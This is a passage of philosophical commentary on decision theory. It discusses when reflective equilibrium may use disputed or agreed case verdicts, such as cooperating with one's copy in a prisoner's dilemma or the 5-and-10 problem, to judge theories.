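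This conflicts with a common form of reflective equilibrium, in which verdicts about cases and general principles support each other directly. Leong used reflective equilibrium to defend moving from one framework to another. DiGiovanni's restriction seems right when the verdict itself is in dispute. If someone believes that she is an algorithm only because this implies cooperating with her copy, and then cooperates because she is an algorithm, she has given a defector no reason to agree. An argument about personal identity that doesn't involve prisoner's dilemmas could give the defector a reason.

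His restriction is less convincing when both sides agree on the verdict. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should take the 10 over the 5, and they were sure of this before anyone had a theory of counterfactuals. A theory that recommends the 5 is probably wrong, even if nobody can yet identify the error.
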